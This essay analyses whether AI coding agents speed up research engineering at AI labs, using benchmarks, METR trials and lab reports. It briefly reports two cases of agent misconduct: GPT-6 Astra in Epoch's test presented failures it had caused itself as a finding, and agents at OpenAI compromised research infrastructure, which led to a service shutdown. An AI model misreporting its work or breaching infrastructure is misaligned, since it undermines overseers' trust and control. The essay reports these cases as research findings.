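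Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. Goodfire's engineers worked on inference code when they modified SGLang to collect activations from a trillion-parameter model. So agents were weakest at work close to the specialist engineering that research on very large models had needed from people.

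OpenAI's September report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), had explained how the company judged success. An AI classifier examined researchers' sessions with agents and decided whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks whose actual outcome it could determine, and grouped them by how long a person would probably have taken.

This method has the advantage of using real tasks, set by people who needed the results. But tasks with a clear outcome may be easier than those without one, and an AI judge may miss the same errors as the agent it is judging. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, so part of the improvement may have come from people learning what agents do well.

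The success rates in the September report included tasks that people had helped with. Over the previous six months, researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. To do this, they had to notice that the agent was going wrong and know what to tell it.

OpenAI also gave some evidence that did not depend on a classifier. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical support. Engineers used to spend time answering those requests, and colleagues told OpenAI that agents were excellent at answering them.

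Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. The estimate weights each task by how long it would take a person, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. In an example from The Rundown AI, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, fixed and tested it, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

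### Jones's test, applied to machines

Jones asked whether an engineer could write a substantial pull request for a major machine-learning library. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around nearly the same question. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes how more than 20 experienced open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also set the criteria for judging whether they would accept a solution.

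Some criteria are "blocking", meaning a maintainer would refuse a change that failed one. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise its score depends on how many of the remaining criteria it meets, with more weight on the important ones.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, made the tasks larger and added more blocking criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Grok 4.7 28.6%. In November Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer model, Claude Fable 5.2. Rejected solutions score zero and accepted ones score at most 100%, so at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's solutions met every blocking criterion.

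The tasks resemble informal requests from a colleague more than exam questions. A request might mention a bug in one part of the code when a similar part has the same bug, and a good engineer would fix both. Cognition also expects agents to reuse existing code, follow the codebase's conventions and write tests that would catch a real mistake. These habits help other engineers build on the work.

Many human engineers would also lose points on these tasks, so a score below 50% does not mean that agents are half as good as people. Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project accepted in 80% of the tasks, and its reviewers frequently found subtle problems in the accepted changes. Cognition has a commercial interest in the subject, though low scores for the best models do little to promote coding agents.

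Agents do better when the goal is precise. FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, uses 48 published computer-science papers with released code. The researchers delete the code for each paper's main contribution and give an agent five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that works better than the original. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the 48, according to *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026).

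The result is impressive because the agents had to beat specialists at their own problem. But the specialists had already found a problem worth solving, built the surrounding software and decided how to measure success. If a research lead gives an engineer all of that, the remaining work is mostly the part that agents now often do better.

### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could do more of a project by giving them tasks from its own work, such as planning research. It graded the results by the standards it applies to employees, and would consider a task safe to hand over only if the model met every item on the grading list.

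*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the items on average in the October round. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the limit on the tested models' output length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

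The experiment's conclusion would have been wrong even if its code had run without errors. A research engineer who noticed the missing answers would have raised the limit and rerun the experiment. In safety research, the same mistake could make a model look incapable of something dangerous when it had only run out of space to answer.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch tested six newer models in November, and that none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for anyone who wants agents to check each other.

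Epoch had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one at the first try. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen with other tasks. Until a model can usually do a task acceptably at the first try, somebody has to find and correct its mistakes, so a model that scores 82% may save much less than 82% of a person's time.

The four tests cover these parts of a research engineer's job:

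| Test | Part of the job | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own tasks | Coding, running experiments and fixing problems inside a lab | 46% of two- to four-hour tasks |
| Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 | Changing a shared codebase to a maintainer's standard | 49.1% average score |
| FrontierCS 2, reported by Faisal | Building a method when the problem and measure of success are fixed | 28 of 48 tasks |
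| Epoch AI's tasks, reported by Hong | Planning, running and interpreting research | 82% of grading items, but no task up to standard |

None of them tests whether an agent can maintain a large system for years or work out which tools a research team will need next, and none focuses on safety research.

### Do agents make people faster?

An agent can finish many tasks without making its user much faster, because the user has to explain the work, check it and sometimes redo it. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR chose at random whether to allow AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use it. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had saved them time.

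The tools in that trial are long out of date, but it still shows that people can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. METR began a second trial with newer tools, but in February 2026 it reported that many developers were unwilling to do some of their work without AI. They withheld the tasks they most wanted AI for, so the trial probably underestimated the benefit.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at a whole company. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

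METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, as Lorica (2026) recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The assessment had no control group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also measures how fast models improve, not how much time an individual engineer saves. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, warned later that month in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were getting harder to measure.

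There is less evidence on whether senior engineers gain more than juniors. Managers told MATS Research that they do, but these were impressions, and METR's 2025 trial is a reason to be careful with impressions. That trial included only experienced developers, so it could not compare the two groups. Earlier randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company pointed to larger gains for less experienced staff, but those trials were of a tool that suggested code as people typed. A junior can judge a suggested line more easily than the design of a whole feature, so the advantage may well have moved to senior engineers as agents took on larger pieces of work.

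### Why faster engineering has a limited effect

Suppose a research project takes 100 working days, with 60 spent on engineering and 40 on choosing the question, designing the experiment and checking what the results mean. If agents make engineering five times as fast, it takes 12 days and the whole project takes 52, which makes the project about 1.9 times as fast (100 ÷ 52). Engineering falls from 60% of the time to about 23% (12 ÷ 52), and the other tasks take up the remaining 77%.

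Even if engineering took no time, the project would still need 40 days, so it could run at most 2.5 times faster. Once engineering is down to 12 days, doubling its speed would save another six days, while cutting the other work by a quarter would save ten. The overall speed-up matches METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic only by coincidence, because the 60% engineering share and the fivefold engineering speed-up are invented.

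A fivefold speed-up may also be an overestimate. Suppose a task takes an engineer three hours, and briefing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the engineer does the task by hand. With a 46% success rate, the task takes an average of 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours, so the engineer is only 1.4 times faster than working alone. At 79%, the speed-up is about 2.7 times, but at 25% there is almost no gain.

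Engineers can do better than this by rescuing a failed attempt instead of starting again, or by running several agents at once. More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. But someone still has to check the agents' output. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners on updating old scientific software, which found that much of the work moved from writing code to verifying results.

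### Fewer engineers or better ones?

These measurements could mean that agents make engineers less scarce. Researchers can now often ask an agent to build a tool or fix an experiment instead of waiting for an engineer. In the example, each project needs 12 days of engineering instead of 60, so a lab with plenty of engineers and few good questions would have even less reason to hire another.

The emptier office hours at OpenAI are good evidence for this reading because they suggest that researchers asked their colleagues for less help. OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about a hypothetical trade, and the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If a team's output is proportional to its size, that respondent thought agents made the remaining staff at least 1.7 times as productive. Respondents may have overestimated the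 benefit, as the developers in METR's trial did.

The other reading is that agents make expert engineers more valuable, because someone has to judge the code and build the systems that agents work in. The 25% success rate on inference code and the FrontierCode scores favour this reading. OpenAI's interviewees complained about "AI slop" and criticised agents' research judgement.

Agents also create engineering problems. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with much tighter restrictions, and teams had to rebuild their workflows to fit them. Designing an environment where thousands of agents can run experiments without breaking into anything takes very good engineers, and labs had far less need for this work in 2021.

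Both readings can be true of the same lab. Suppose that 52 of the 60 engineering days in the example are routine and eight need an expert, and that agents cut the routine part to four days but leave the expert part unchanged. Engineering still falls to 12 days. If the team starts a new project as soon as it finishes the last, a working year of 260 days changes as follows:

| Work | Days per project before | Days per project after | Days per year before | Days per year after |
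|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine engineering | 52 | 4 | 135 | 20 |
| Expert engineering | 8 | 8 | 21 | 40 |
| Choosing questions and checking results | 40 | 40 | 104 | 200 |
| Total | 100 | 52 | 260 | 260 |

The team's need for routine engineering falls by 85%, while its need for expert engineering nearly doubles because it completes five projects a year instead of 2.6. Its need for people to choose questions and check results also nearly doubles, from a higher starting level. If the team lacks the good questions or computing power for more projects, the number of projects does not rise, and neither does its need for experts.

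Coding agents may affect small safety organisations differently from the labs. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices, or about $620,000 over a working year. That is more than the top salary in OpenAI's advert for an alignment researcher. A non-profit paying list prices would probably use agents much more sparingly, and a good engineer who reduced wasted agent time could save it a lot of money.

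It is unclear how long the second reading will hold, because agents may learn to do the expert's work too. OpenAI's success rate on two- to four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. Its interviewees said that people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and says such a system could also work on safety.
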